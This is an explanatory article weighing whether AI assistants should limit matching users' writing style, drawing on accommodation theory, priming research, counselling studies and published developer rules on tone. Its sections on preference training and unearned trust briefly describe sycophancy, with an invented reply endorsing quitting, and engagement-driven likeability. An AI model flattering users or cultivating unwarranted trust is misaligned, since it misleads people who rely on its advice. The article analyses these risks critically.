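# Should AI assistants limit how closely they match a user's way of writing?

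## What linguistic convergence is

Linguistic convergence is when a speaker's style becomes more like that of the person they are talking to. People pick up each other's words, sentence patterns and tone, mostly without noticing. Chat assistants built on large language models do it too. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) analysed real conversations in eight languages between people and two older versions of ChatGPT, and found that the assistant adapted to its users' style considerably more than the users adapted to the assistant's. How much of this is desirable is an open question, which Knoeferle, Möller and colleagues (2025) discuss in *How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?*, with differences of age, gender and language background in mind.

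Suppose a user writes to an assistant: "ngl im cooked, boss went off on me in front of EVERYONE n i aint going back. quitting tn 😭😭". An assistant that converges might answer: "omg in front of everyone?? thats brutal 😭 u aint wrong to be mad. dont quit tn tho, sleep on it". An assistant that keeps its usual style, which researchers call maintenance, might write: "That sounds humiliating, and it makes sense that you're angry. I'd hold off on quitting tonight, though. Sleep on it first." An assistant that diverges makes its style less like the user's than it usually is, and might write: "A reprimand delivered before colleagues is a legitimate grievance. It would nevertheless be prudent to postpone any decision regarding resignation."

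The advice is the same in all three replies. The assistant could also have written, in its usual tidy prose, that resigning tonight is a reasonable response to such treatment. That reply would fully adopt the user's opinion without copying any of the user's style.

### The layers that can match

The user's message has at least eight features that a reply can copy or leave alone.

| Layer | What it consists of | In the user's message |
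|---|---|---|
| Function words | Articles, pronouns, prepositions, conjunctions, negations and the like | "i" and "me", but no "my" before "boss" |
| Vocabulary | Choice of nouns, verbs, adjectives, slang | "cooked", "went off on" |
| Sentence form | Grammatical patterns, whatever words fill them | A last sentence with no subject |
| Length | Words or sentences per turn | 19 words |
| Punctuation and emoji | Marks, capitals, symbols | No apostrophes, capitals for stress, two crying faces |
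| Dialect | Features that mark a region, class or ethnic group | "aint" |
| Emotional intensity | How strongly the message expresses feeling | Close to panic |
| Stance | The opinion or judgment the message expresses | Quitting tonight is right |

Researchers pay particular attention to function words because they reflect style more than topic and people hardly notice using them. Shared vocabulary is harder to interpret. Two people discussing a toothache will both say "tooth", and partners also settle on one name for a thing to keep track of it (lexical entrainment, or a "conceptual pact"). People can also repeat a sentence structure with mostly different words. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, gives the example of a person who hears "I gave you the book" and then says "you sent your mother the letter", when "you sent the letter to your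 mother" would have worked equally well. Giles and Gardikiotis (2025), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, list recent studies of convergence in texting abbreviations and emoji.

Convergence in one of these layers does not imply convergence in another. Eberstadt compared eight pairs of openly available models, each made up of a plain text predictor and a version its developers had trained further to follow instructions. The further-trained version's replies were closer in meaning to the preceding turn in all eight pairs, but closer in vocabulary in only four and further away in the other four. The claim that an assistant "matches its users" is therefore vague unless it specifies the layer.

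Emotional intensity is harder to classify because it is partly style and partly stance. A reply that shares the user's panic also implies that the situation deserves panic.

### Communication accommodation theory

Much of the research on convergence starts from communication accommodation theory, which the social psychologist Howard Giles and his colleagues began to build in the 1970s. According to *Communication Accommodation Theory* (Gallois, Ogay and Giles, 2005), the founders were dissatisfied with a sociolinguistics that described how speech varied between social settings without explaining why speakers shift. They use "accommodation" to mean any adjustment of one's language toward a partner, away from a partner, or to help a partner understand, and they view it as motivated.

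One motive is approval. People tend to like those who resemble them, so a speaker who wants to be liked converges if it seems worth the effort. Another is understanding, which usually favours convergence but can call for the opposite: a therapist may deliberately talk less than a patient so that the patient will talk more. The last is identity. Speakers keep or exaggerate their own style to show that they belong to a group their partner does not.

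Listeners generally respond well to convergence, but their reaction depends a lot on why they think the speaker is doing it. Gallois and colleagues recount a 1976 experiment in which listeners welcomed convergence when they attributed it to a wish to break down cultural barriers, but not when they attributed it to pressure from the situation. A listener who suspects that the speaker is mocking an accent will resent it. In settings with strong norms, such as a job interview, a 1984 study found that listeners judged speakers by whether they followed the norms rather than by whether they converged. That result seems relevant to assistants, which often fill roles, such as tutor, clerk or adviser, that come with expectations about how to talk.

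Speakers also misjudge what they are converging on. In one study of pairs with unequal status, the higher-status speakers slowed down and let their accents become less standard, while the lower-status speakers sped up and made theirs more standard. Their speech diverged by any outside measure, but both sides thought they were converging because each was adjusting to a stereotype of the other.

Over-accommodation can come from the same mistake, when a speaker adjusts to an idea of the partner's group and overshoots, as in the baby talk that some people use with older people. In Giles and Gardikiotis's account, an adjustment counts as over-accommodation when the recipient perceives it as going past the desired level. Because this is a judgment, a transcript alone cannot establish whether over-accommodation has occurred. Over-convergence is a measured quantity, defined as convergence above what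 people show in comparable conversations. A user might feel patronised by a reply with an ordinary convergence score, or be delighted by one that scores far above the human level. Giles and Gardikiotis also cite an experiment in which people rated over-accommodating robots more favourably than robots that adjusted too little, so people may give machines some leeway.

Fowler, Gasiorek and Giles (2025) concede in *Communication accommodation theory in quantitative research* that after fifty years researchers still do not measure the theory's core concepts consistently. Two studies that both report "accommodation" may therefore not have measured the same thing. The paper offers a standard questionnaire as a remedy.

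### Alignment as automatic priming

The psychologists Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod explain the same behaviour with far less appeal to motives. In *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue* (2004) they argue that the mental representations of two people in conversation become aligned at many levels through a largely automatic process. (AI researchers use "alignment" for something different, fitting a system to human values or instructions.)

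Garrod and Pickering (2004) explain the mechanism in two steps in *Why is conversation so easy?*. First, the mind uses the same representations to understand language and to produce it. Second, hearing a word or construction activates its representation, which makes it easier for the listener to use when they next speak. This second step is called priming. In one laboratory experiment that Knoeferle and colleagues describe, speakers reused the sentence structure they had just heard in about 80 percent of their picture descriptions when the verb was the same, and in 65 percent when it was different.

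Priming at one level of language strengthens priming at others. People are more likely to say "the sheep that is red", an odd phrase, after hearing "the goat that is red" than after "the door that is red", because sheep and goats are related in meaning. Pickering and Garrod argue that these small borrowings of words and grammar help partners reach a shared picture of what they are talking about with little effort. On their account, speakers need to work out what is in the other's mind only when these simpler mechanisms fail. Partners presumably align even when they are quarrelling or lying to each other, because they still have to understand each other.

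*Is alignment always the result of automatic priming?* (2004), a commentary published with the original article, objects that automatic processes cannot explain much of what happens in dialogue, and argues for adding processes that are less automatic but not fully deliberate. Pickering and Garrod replied in *The interactive-alignment model*, defending the minimal role they give to modelling the partner. The two sides disagree less than this suggests, since Garrod and Pickering had already allowed that a speaker's goals can inhibit or promote alignment. Beliefs about the partner also appear to matter, as Knoeferle and colleagues report that people align more with a computer they think is simple than with one they think is advanced.

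### What each account predicts about a machine

Both theories are about people, so applying them to software takes some inference. According to accommodation theory, a speaker with no wish for approval and no group to belong to has no reason to converge. If an assistant converges anyway, either its training has produced something that works like a wish for approval, or the theory does not describe it. If it does have such a motive, it should converge more when approval is at stake and stop converging when another goal calls for distance.

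Priming predicts that any system that reads and writes with the same machinery, and in which recent input makes similar output more likely, will match everybody on every layer until something holds it back. Language models fit that description fairly well. Eberstadt found that in all sixteen models tested, the preceding turn increased the reuse of rare grammatical patterns more than common ones, as priming does in people. But rare patterns may also be tied to particular topics, as Eberstadt points out, so the resemblance proves little about the mechanism. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, avoid the issue by using the neutral word "adaptation".

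A developer who wants less matching has to add something that counteracts it if it is a by-product of reading the context, or change the reward if training has rewarded it. Accommodation theory is still relevant in either case, because the user is a person and may well read friendliness or respect into a matching reply that had no motive behind it.

### How a language model comes to match its context

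A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece given the conversation so far, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. The model learns these probabilities in pretraining, when developers adjust it to predict the next piece across an enormous collection of documents. Most documents keep the same style throughout, so slang in the context makes slang in the continuation more probable. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) propose that this causes convergence in models, which they note lack the social goals that drive it in people. This remains a hypothesis, because their experiments did not isolate the cause. Models also match text other than the user's. When Blevins and colleagues had models take over one speaker's part in existing dialogues, the models' first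 lines were, much like human ones on most measures, closer to the earlier lines of the speaker they had replaced than to the partner's.

Preference training comes afterwards. People rate or compare a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to make the kinds of answers people rated highly more probable. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict the ratings and then scores the first model's answers during training. Preference training could give the assistant a settled voice of its own, which would work as maintenance. It could also reward convergence, if raters like answers that sound like themselves. Eberstadt raises this second possibility, citing evidence that people think better of those they see as similar to themselves, but does not test it.

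Raters may also like to hear that they are right. Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the cost of accuracy or good advice, whereas convergence concerns only style. In the invented case, the reply that endorses resigning tonight is sycophantic, however formal its prose, and the slangy reply that says "dont quit tn tho" is not. Preference training could still cause both, or they could occur together in practice.

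### What a limit would apply to

"Should assistants limit convergence?" is too vague to answer unless it specifies which features of writing to limit and for which users. A developer could have an assistant follow the user's vocabulary and length while limiting emoji, borrowed dialect and emotional intensity, and each of those choices has its own drawbacks. The limit could cover every user or only some, such as children or people in distress, whom the assistant would first have to recognise.

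Giles and Gardikiotis discuss a distinction between personalization, in which a system adapts to users, possibly without their knowledge, and customization, in which users choose the settings themselves. A limit on convergence could be a default that users can turn off or a setting that they have to request. Neither would apply when a user asks the assistant to draft a letter in the user's own voice, since matching is then part of the task. An assistant can also match a user's style only partly, or keep its own, without diverging from the user or becoming cold.

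One view is that assistants should match their users' style freely, as considerate people do with each other. Another is that they should stay closer to a style of their own, because matching may lead users to trust answers more than they should and check them less. A third is that assistants should limit how much they agree with users, not how closely they match their style.

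## The case for matching the user's style

A user and an assistant understand each other more easily when they use the same words for the same things, which is the first reason to let the assistant match the user's style freely.

### Shared words

In 1996 the psychologists Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark proposed an explanation for lexical entrainment, the habit people in conversation have of settling on one name for a thing. Almost anything can go by several names, and each presents it differently. The same dog may be "the poodle", "the puppy" or "the one that bites". When one partner offers a name and the other goes along with it, they temporarily agree to think of the thing that way, an agreement Brennan and Clark called a conceptual pact. On their account, the pact binds only the people who made it, so a newcomer can use a different name without breaking it.

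In *When conceptual pacts are broken*, Metzing and Brennan (2003) tested how listeners react when a speaker drops a name the two have settled on. Participants followed a speaker's instructions about a set of objects until they had settled on names such as "the shiny cylinder". Then either the same speaker or a new one referred to the object, using either the settled name or a different one such as "the silver pipe". Listeners found the object equally quickly whichever speaker used the settled name, but they were slower to look at it when the original speaker used a different name than when the new speaker did. Listeners seem to expect a partner to keep using a settled name unless the partner means something else.

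Psycholinguists disagree about how early in comprehension such effects begin. *Partner-specific adaptation in dialogue* presents a new analysis of the same experiment and concludes, contrary to Pickering and Garrod among others, that the effects need not come late. For an assistant, the timing matters much less than what the listener infers from the change.

Suppose a user asks about her father's heart attack and the assistant writes "myocardial infarction" throughout. The assistant never agreed to use her term, so it hasn't broken a pact. But she has the same reason to wonder whether the new name means something different, perhaps a milder event or a complication, and she can't check by looking at the thing being named. Even if she knows the terms are equivalent, she has to translate each time. An assistant that says "heart attack", and mentions once that the hospital letter may call it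 a myocardial infarction, avoids both problems. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) similarly suggests that doctors listen for the terms a patient uses, fit their explanations to the patient's level of understanding, and start out too simple rather than too complicated.

A shared word can also hide a misunderstanding. In *Patient understanding of commonly used medical vocabulary* (1987), nearly half of the patients defined "hypertension" as being nervous or easily upset, and one in four took "orally" to mean how often to take a medicine. If a patient who thought hypertension meant nervousness mentioned it to an assistant, and the assistant repeated the word, the two would be discussing different conditions. So an assistant that adopts a user's term sometimes needs to ask what the user means by it.

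*The impact of matching the patient's vocabulary* (2004) reports a trial at an inner-city general practice that randomly assigned 62 patients to a doctor who used the patient's own vocabulary or one who used medical vocabulary. The patients had all come about sexual or bodily functions or anatomy, where the choice of words can be awkward. Among the 60 who completed a questionnaire, those whose doctor had used their words were more satisfied overall and scored higher on relief of distress, ease of communication, rapport and intention to follow the advice.

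The questionnaire recorded how patients felt straight after the visit and did not test what they had understood, so it only indirectly supports the argument that matching helps understanding. The doctors also knew which vocabulary they were using, so they may have behaved differently in other ways. Still, the trial deliberately changed the doctors' words, whereas most research on matching is observational.

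### Rapport in counselling and teaching

Rapport helps some kinds of work succeed. In *Therapist-Client Language Matching*, Borelli, Sohn and colleagues (2019) write that the quality of the alliance between therapist and client is one of the most reliable predictors of how treatment turns out. They describe matching as something therapists aim for. A therapist might adopt a client's phrase, such as "rag on" for playful teasing, which can show the client that the therapist understands the experience and that it is safe to talk about.

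Experiments on body language suggest that matching people's behavior can make them like you more. *The chameleon effect* (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, 2026) describes research in which people liked a conversation partner more, and found the conversation smoother, when the partner copied movements such as foot-shaking. In another study, the partner moved their left hand when the person moved their left hand, instead of mirroring the movement. People liked that partner less than one who did not copy them at all. An assistant that gets a user's slang slightly wrong may run a similar risk, though this is a guess because the study tested hand movements rather than writing.

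Studies of therapy transcripts mostly find that therapists and clients have a better relationship when their language is more similar. *Measuring Linguistic Synchrony in Psychotherapy* (Shapira, Atzil-Slonim and colleagues, 2022) summarises work by Lord and colleagues on 122 sessions of motivational interviewing, a kind of counselling that tries to draw out a client's own reasons for change. Therapists and clients matched each other's use of function words more closely in the sessions with high empathy ratings.

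Shapira and colleagues analysed 872 Hebrew-language therapy sessions from 74 client-therapist pairs, comparing how often each person used each part of speech in each session. When a pair's language matched more closely than usual for that pair, both people rated the alliance higher at the end of the session, and the client reported functioning better at the start of the next one. The match had no reliable link with the client's functioning at the start of the same session, so the matching does not seem to have come merely from the client arriving in a good state.

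The link is small, however. By their estimates, a session in which the pair's language was closer by one standard deviation was followed by a next-session score about 0.9 points higher on a 40-point scale, where a change of 5 points counts as clinically reliable. But pairs whose language was closer on average over the whole treatment had clients who reported worse functioning, by about 1.4 points per standard deviation, which surprised Shapira and colleagues. Perhaps therapists adapt more to clients who are doing badly throughout. The data cannot settle this, because nobody assigned therapists to match more or less.

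Smaller studies do not help much. Borelli and colleagues followed seven mothers with a history of substance dependence through a 12-session therapy and found that lower style matching early on predicted more distress afterwards. Matching fell during that therapy, whereas closeness rose in the 74 Hebrew-speaking pairs. *Reciprocal language style matching in psychotherapy research* covers a single client over seven sessions and found that matching predicted how often the alliance ruptured. According to *The role of interpersonal coordination dynamics in alliance rupture and repair processes*, a systematic review, matching began to fall just before the ruptures.

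The largest study of outcomes went slightly against the argument. *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations* (Althoff, Clark and Leskovec, 2016) examined a year of crisis counselling by text message. After each conversation the service asked texters whether they felt better, the same or worse, and they answered in 15,555 cases, about a fifth of the total. The study compared the 40 most successful and 40 least successful of the 113 counsellors with enough rated conversations. It measured matching as how much more likely a counsellor was to use a type of function word right after the texter had used it than in general. The result was 0.029 for the more successful counsellors and 0.032 for the less successful.

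That gap of 0.3 percentage points is statistically significant in so much text, but no texter could have noticed it. Both groups of counsellors converged more than the texters did (0.019), so the result doesn't support refusing to match, though it does count against the idea that more matching is always better. Althoff and colleagues suggest that the better counsellors had more control over the conversation, because people with more power in a conversation tend to coordinate less.

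Other differences between the groups were larger. The more successful counsellors avoided closely copying the texter's message. When someone opened with a short, unclear account of their problem, all counsellors tended to write longer replies rather than match the texter's brevity, and the more successful ones did so more. Texters also followed their counsellors' lead. For instance, they were about 4 to 5 percent more likely to write about the future just after the counsellor had done so, and texters who wrote more about the future were more likely to feel better afterwards. A counsellor who only mirrored a despairing texter would not introduce anything new for them to follow.

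Matching seems to matter even less in one-off written advice. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Prediction and Important Counseling Experience for Perceived Helpfulness*, built a model to predict how many helpful votes each of 15,058 answers on a Chinese counselling forum received. About 93 percent of the influence on the predictions came from the counsellor's own language. About 4 percent came from similarity between question and answer in topic, emotion and style combined, with style matching alone contributing less than 1 percent. The difference is partly due to the final model using 46 measures of the counsellor's language and only a few of similarity. Anyone browsing the forum could also vote, so many voters had not written the question whose style the counsellor might have matched.

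Empathic reflection, in which a therapist says back to the client what the client has expressed, is a related technique. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott et al., 2023), a meta-analysis, found no reliable benefit from using it on its own. Reflection concerns content more than style, but if repeating a client's meaning doesn't reliably help, it would be surprising if matching the client's pronouns helped a lot.

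There is much less evidence about teaching. *Modeling Linguistic (A)Synchrony* mentions a link between synchrony and positive evaluations of teacher–student relationships, but synchrony here includes breathing, movement and gesture as well as language. Borelli and colleagues cite a study in which groups of strangers with more similar styles were more cohesive and did better at a difficult cognitive task. It is plausible, but only by analogy with these findings, that a tutor that sounds a little like its student might keep the student working for longer.

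### The default voice

An assistant that doesn't match the user's style still writes in some style, and advocates of matching can argue that this style is never neutral. Complete sentences with full punctuation resemble the writing of people with a long formal education and office jobs. A lawyer who writes this way gets an answer in something like her own voice without the assistant adapting, while a user who writes "ngl im cooked" gets an answer in someone else's. If the assistant had to keep its own style, only the second user would need to adjust, even though the rule treats both the same.

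Accommodation theory suggests another reason an assistant's unvarying prose could hurt users: they may read group identity into it, although nobody intended it. Some users may start writing more like the assistant in the hope of being taken seriously. Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau (2025), in *Language Style Matching in Large Language Models*, cite research that suggests this hope has some basis, since models gave lower-quality answers to non-mainstream varieties of English.

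This argument is about who, in fairness, should have to adapt. It does not show that these users want an assistant to write like them. Some may prefer standard prose from a machine, or find borrowed slang insulting.

### The argument for more matching

Durandard and colleagues go beyond defending the matching that assistants already do and hold that there should be more of it. They start from how common it is among people, who match each other's function words in online chats, on social media and even in letters as well as face to face. It also tends to accompany good relationships. Coworkers whose styles align like each other more, and the relationships of couples whose styles align are more stable. Durandard and colleagues infer that people treat a matching style as a sign of social and psychological closeness. Developers are now putting language models into education and mental health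 support, where, they argue, it is not enough to think of a model as a device for exchanging information. The models they measured matched at or below the low end of the human range, so they devised ways to raise the score. (Blevins's finding that ChatGPT adapted more than its users did is not necessarily in conflict with this, because two styles can remain far apart while one speaker does most of the adjusting.)

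They do not recommend matching for every task. They see one advantage of their methods as letting a developer use them case by case, where "high social trust and engagement" are critical. They also warn that people could use a matching assistant for manipulation, and that users may forget they are dealing with a machine and trust it too much. As a safeguard, they propose telling users when and how the assistant is adapting to them.

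The argument is weakest where it moves from people to machines. Between people, a matching style is some evidence of attention, because speakers mostly produce it without trying. But a developer can deliberately raise an assistant's matching score without improving its grasp of the user's problem. Durandard and colleagues checked that their methods raised the score and that the text stayed fluent. They did not test whether users felt better understood or whether the assistant actually understood them better.

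An advocate could answer that it doesn't matter where the matching comes from if users benefit from it. The doctors in the vocabulary trial were also told to match their patients, and the patients still reported more rapport. But those patients may have thought the matching was spontaneous, and a user who has read a notice that the assistant adapts to them would not.

### Keeping the words and dropping the tone

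Understanding and rapport may not need the same kind of matching. An assistant could say "heart attack" to a user who says "heart attack" and still keep its own punctuation, emoji and emotional level. The user would understand it just as well, and the assistant would avoid echoing the user's panic. Therapists already separate the two kinds of matching to some extent. *A computational approach to measure the linguistic characteristics of psychotherapy* found that therapists slowed their speech when patients sped up and generally did not mirror their patients consistently.

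Defenders of free matching can reply that words and tone are hard to separate. "Cooked" describes the user's situation, but it is also slang. A patient's word for a part of the body may be a nursery word or a swear word, and an assistant can't keep it without taking on some of the patient's tone. Defenders can also point to the vocabulary trial, in which doctors were told to change only their words and rapport still rose. Shared terms seem to build rapport by themselves, so a developer who keeps them to help understanding will also get some rapport, even if that wasn't the aim.

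How much this reply matters depends on why a developer wants the limit. If the aim is to reduce rapport, for fear that it makes users less careful, the developer cannot count on succeeding while the assistant keeps using the user's vocabulary. The trial is more encouraging for developers who only want to stop an assistant from echoing distress or putting on a dialect, since patients felt more rapport with doctors who used their words and presumably still sounded like doctors.

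## The case for limiting convergence

A developer can limit how closely an assistant matches its users in two ways. A cap lets the assistant adapt to a user only up to a set level, such as the amount of convergence people show in comparable conversations. A steady voice is one style that the assistant uses with everybody and changes only when a user asks.

When replying to the user who wanted to quit after the boss's outburst, a capped assistant could use looser sentences and perhaps one emoji where the user had used two. An assistant with a steady voice would answer in its usual prose and switch to slang only if the user wrote something like "talk to me like a mate would". Both could still copy the user's word "boss", since neither limit has to cover vocabulary.

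People converge to different degrees, so there is no single human rate at which to cap an assistant's convergence. In the crisis conversations that Althoff and colleagues studied, counsellors converged more than texters did, and whoever set the cap would have to decide which of the two an assistant should resemble.

In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) recommend capping how far a chatbot's style shifts or spreading the change over several turns. If the cap applied only to each shift, an assistant could still gradually come to write very much like the user. Brandt and Wang would probably not object, because they want companion chatbots to feel more personal and worry that abrupt changes make the chatbots seem incoherent. The main argument for a cap, however, is that matching a user's style wins people over too easily.

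### Unearned trust

That argument has five premises:

1. People take a similar style as a sign of shared background and good will.
2. In a person, the sign costs something and carries information.
3. In a language model, it is free and carries no information about background or good will.
4. Trust that rests on a sign without information behind it is unearned.
5. Developers should not build assistants that attract unearned trust.

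Developers should limit how closely assistants match a user's writing. Gulati and Oliver (2026) make a similar argument in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, though they do not discuss style matching and present no new data. They contrast factory operators, who get formal training and learn how far to trust a machine by watching it perform, with chatbot users, who often base their trust on how the conversation feels.

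People seem to read similarity as closeness, though the 1976 experiment suggests that this depends on the motive they see behind the similarity. People also hardly notice function words, so they can't always be drawing a conscious inference from them. The argument still holds if matching makes users more trusting without their noticing. It may even be stronger, because nobody can correct for an influence they are unaware of. It is less clear that any of this applies to software, since users know that ChatGPT does not share their background. Gulati and Oliver think this knowledge protects people very little, and point out that users have attributed intentions and authority to chatbots since ELIZA, a simple chat program from 1966.

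The second premise conflates having an accent or dialect with converging during a conversation. An accent or dialect takes years to acquire, so someone who has one probably did grow up among people who speak that way. Convergence within a conversation takes much less effort and, if Pickering and Garrod are right, is largely automatic. It can still show that a speaker was listening, since people can't pick up words they didn't hear, but people can listen closely without good will. Accommodation theory does attribute a motive to convergence, often a wish for approval, but people who intend to deceive also want approval. Gulati and Oliver list adaptive communication among the traits that help salespeople build trust and persuade. People already deceive each other in this way, so the premise should be weakened. Between people, a similar style is decent evidence of a shared background but weak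 evidence of good will.

The third premise is mostly right. A model can write like a Glaswegian teenager in one conversation and just as easily like a solicitor in the next, without having been either. Matching a user's style does show that the model has processed the user's message, because a system that pasted in stock replies could not do it. It does not show that the model's developer wishes the user well or that the answer is correct, and it may even mislead users. If models do serve speakers of non-mainstream English less well, an assistant that replied in such a variety might sound most like an insider where its answers were worst.

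Unearned trust is not always misplaced. If an assistant is usually right about medicines and a user distrusts it simply for being a machine, matching could bring the user's trust closer to what the assistant deserves. But the extra trust does not depend on whether the answer is right. A record of being right about medicines gives a user no particular reason to trust the assistant on tax law, but a user who trusts it because it writes "ngl" will trust it on both. The fourth premise therefore holds, but the harm depends on whether people start out trusting the assistant too much or too little, which varies with the user and the subject.

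Even if all five premises were true, they would support a cap of zero rather than a cap at the human rate, at least for features that only win trust. If a model's matching carries no information about good will, that is still true when it matches only as much as a human would. The human rate makes more sense as a compromise, because it would keep some of the benefits for understanding and rapport while stopping an assistant from winning more trust through matching than an ordinary person could.

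### Scale and commercial interest

An AI assistant can mislead far more people than a charming stranger can, because it talks to far more of them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says that systems like ChatGPT interact with hundreds of millions of users. If matching their way of writing makes each user even slightly less careful, many mistakes will go unnoticed.

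Scale also makes some mistakes harder to spot. Suppose a nurse and a builder ask the same assistant whether to move their pensions into a certain fund, and it gives both the same bad advice, in tidy paragraphs for the nurse and short, blunt ones for the builder. If they compare notes, they may think that two advisers have independently agreed. If the assistant had written to both in the same style, they would more easily realise that they had only one opinion. But scale multiplies the benefits of matching as much as the harms, so it does more to make the question important than to answer it.

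The other worry is that matching may serve the company's interests over the user's. Gulati and Oliver suggest thinking of chatbots as highly skilled salespeople, whose goals come from the company that deploys them and may conflict with the user's interests. They mention announcements that advertising may appear in ChatGPT's answers. A company that earns more when people come back has a reason to make its assistant likeable, and matching users' writing is an easy way to do that.

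This makes a developer's own usage figures poor evidence that matching helps users, and it gives some reason to doubt that a voluntary cap would last if it made an assistant less popular. It does not show that matching is bad for users, who also come back to things because they are useful.

Anthropic has already removed some rules about engagement from the system prompts for its assistant Claude, the instructions a developer places at the start of every conversation. In Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), the prompt of 9 June 2026, the company told Claude not to encourage continued engagement or over-reliance. The programmer Simon Willison compared that prompt with the one for the next version, Fable 5.1, and reported in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026) that Anthropic had dropped these rules by September. It kept a narrower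 rule telling Claude not to try to keep a user who is ready to leave. The company may have had harmless reasons, for instance that training had made the longer version unnecessary.

### The reply from politeness and fluency

One objection to the argument against matching is that it would also rule out politeness and good grammar. A model can produce both as easily as it can match a user's style, and Gulati and Oliver name both among the cues that lead people to assume a chatbot is competent. If developers had to remove every trust-building cue that a model can easily produce, they would have to make assistants curt and ungrammatical, which would help nobody.

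The fifth premise, that a feature should be removed if it attracts unearned trust, is wrong because users may lose more from the removal than they gain. A narrower argument would have developers weigh what each feature does for users against the trust it attracts. Fluent prose is easier to read, politeness spares people's feelings, and shared terms can help understanding, so all three are worth having regardless of their effect on trust. Copying a user's "ngl" or crying emoji does much less for the user, apart from any rapport it creates. This narrower argument therefore supports a cap on slang, emoji and borrowed dialect, but not on using the user's vocabulary where it helps understanding.

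Matching is also personal in a way that politeness is not. An assistant is polite to everyone, and people can learn to discount that, as they do a recorded message saying that their call is important. With matching, each user sees only their own version and may not know that other people get a different one. This is a good objection to hidden matching but a weaker one to matching that users know about, since a notice of the kind Durandard and colleagues propose would at least give them a chance to discount it.

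The reply therefore refutes the argument as stated in the five premises, but not the case for limiting the less useful kinds of matching. The strength of that case depends on how much matching increases users' trust.

### The case for a steady voice

A steady voice could be worth having even if matching had no effect on trust, partly because it helps users see what they are dealing with and predict how it will behave. Brandt and Wang argue that covert matching undermines this. A user who doesn't know that the chatbot is copying them may see only that its style keeps changing for no apparent reason. In their experiment with a companion chatbot, participants were more satisfied with a fixed style.

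An assistant whose tone is normally constant can also signal urgency by changing it. If an assistant that is always mild writes "Stop taking these tablets and ring a doctor now", the user will notice. An assistant that has been copying the user's capitals and exclamation marks all week can't signal urgency this way.

Matching a user's style could also be unfair. An assistant might joke more and explain less with people who write casually, and a user who sees only their own conversations would have no way to find out. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI argues that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, so that they can question it. OpenAI makes this argument to explain why it publishes its rules, but the point also applies to tone.

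However, a steady voice can also build unearned trust. Gulati and Oliver list consistent responses among the things that lead users to expect reliability, whether or not anyone can verify the system. A calm voice that never varies may sound like a professional who knows the answer. A developer who chose a steady voice to avoid unearned trust might only be replacing one source of it with another, and would need to test which had the larger effect. Developers can also get some legibility without a steady voice. Brandt and Wang suggest a small indicator that shows when the chatbot is adapting, or an optional "dial" for its style.

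The second reason for a steady voice is user control. People who ask for slang know why the assistant uses it, so they have less reason to mistake it for friendship. Giles and Gardikiotis discuss this as the difference between customization and personalization. Brandt and Wang want users to be able to set a chatbot's tone and opt out of mimicry. An opt-out is weaker than a steady voice because matching stays on until the user turns it off, which matters a good deal if most people never open the settings.

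An assistant that changes its style only on request may also fail users who don't know they can ask. Someone writing in a second language, for example, may need shorter sentences and plainer words, and would be better served by an assistant that noticed this and adapted without being asked. A developer could make an exception for adjustments that help people understand, but the assistant's voice would then be slightly less consistent, and the developer would have to decide which adjustments qualify.

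### What developers' rules say

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules about tone, and these contain pieces of both limits.

The clearest limit is on swearing. In the 9 November 2026 version of the prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), Claude may curse only if the person asks or "curses a lot", and then only "sparingly". The same rule appears in the June prompt for Fable 5 and in the 1 September prompt in *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026). A single swear word from the user is therefore not enough for Claude to swear back, and even a user who swears constantly should get only a few swear words in return. Anthropic gives no figure for "a lot" or "sparingly".

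Anthropic used to have a similar rule for emoji. Claude was to use them only if the user asked for them or had included one in their last message, and to be judicious even then. This was also a cap, and it reset with every message. Part of the rule appears in the September 2025 version of Anthropic's *System prompts* page, and the fuller wording is in *delta prompts*, a third party's copy of older prompts. The tone sections of the 2026 prompts for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 contain no emoji rule.

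Claude may still use emoji with restraint. According to the current version of Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats run on unpublished versions. Anthropic may also delete a rule because the model no longer needs it. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, offers this explanation for a rule that disappeared in April 2026. That rule, a small example of keeping a steady voice, had told Claude to avoid acting out gestures between asterisks unless the person specifically asked for that style.

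Other rules limit matching less directly. Since 30 October 2026, Anthropic has told Opus 5 that it should generally not quote or paraphrase the user's messages unless asked, because this can seem rude. The rule would reduce echoing, though presumably it would not stop Claude from saying "heart attack" when the user does. In the November prompt, Anthropic also warns against reflective listening that "reinforces or amplifies" negative emotions. This limits how closely Claude matches the emotional intensity of a despairing user, but not of a delighted one.

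Anthropic also has Claude adapt to the kind of conversation. In the September prompt for Fable 5.1, it tells Claude not to use headings, bullet points or other formatting in friendly, personal or emotional chats, however the user writes, because formatting seems formal. Users who want a different tone can set one in their preferences. The tone sections don't limit borrowed slang or dialect, although since October Anthropic has asked Opus 5 to write plainly, the way a knowledgeable person would talk.

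OpenAI relies more on defaults. In the Model Spec of 27 October 2025, many of these are "guidelines", which context can override without an explicit instruction. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. Contextual cues or the user's history can also be enough. OpenAI says that such defaults make its models more predictable, which is the legibility argument again. But a default that changes with cues doesn't keep the model's voice steady, and a guideline sets no limit on how far the model can adapt. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions, in December 2025 and on 18 August 2026, and mention no change to this mechanism. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes the default style as warm, empathetic and helpful, and the company provides for adapting it.

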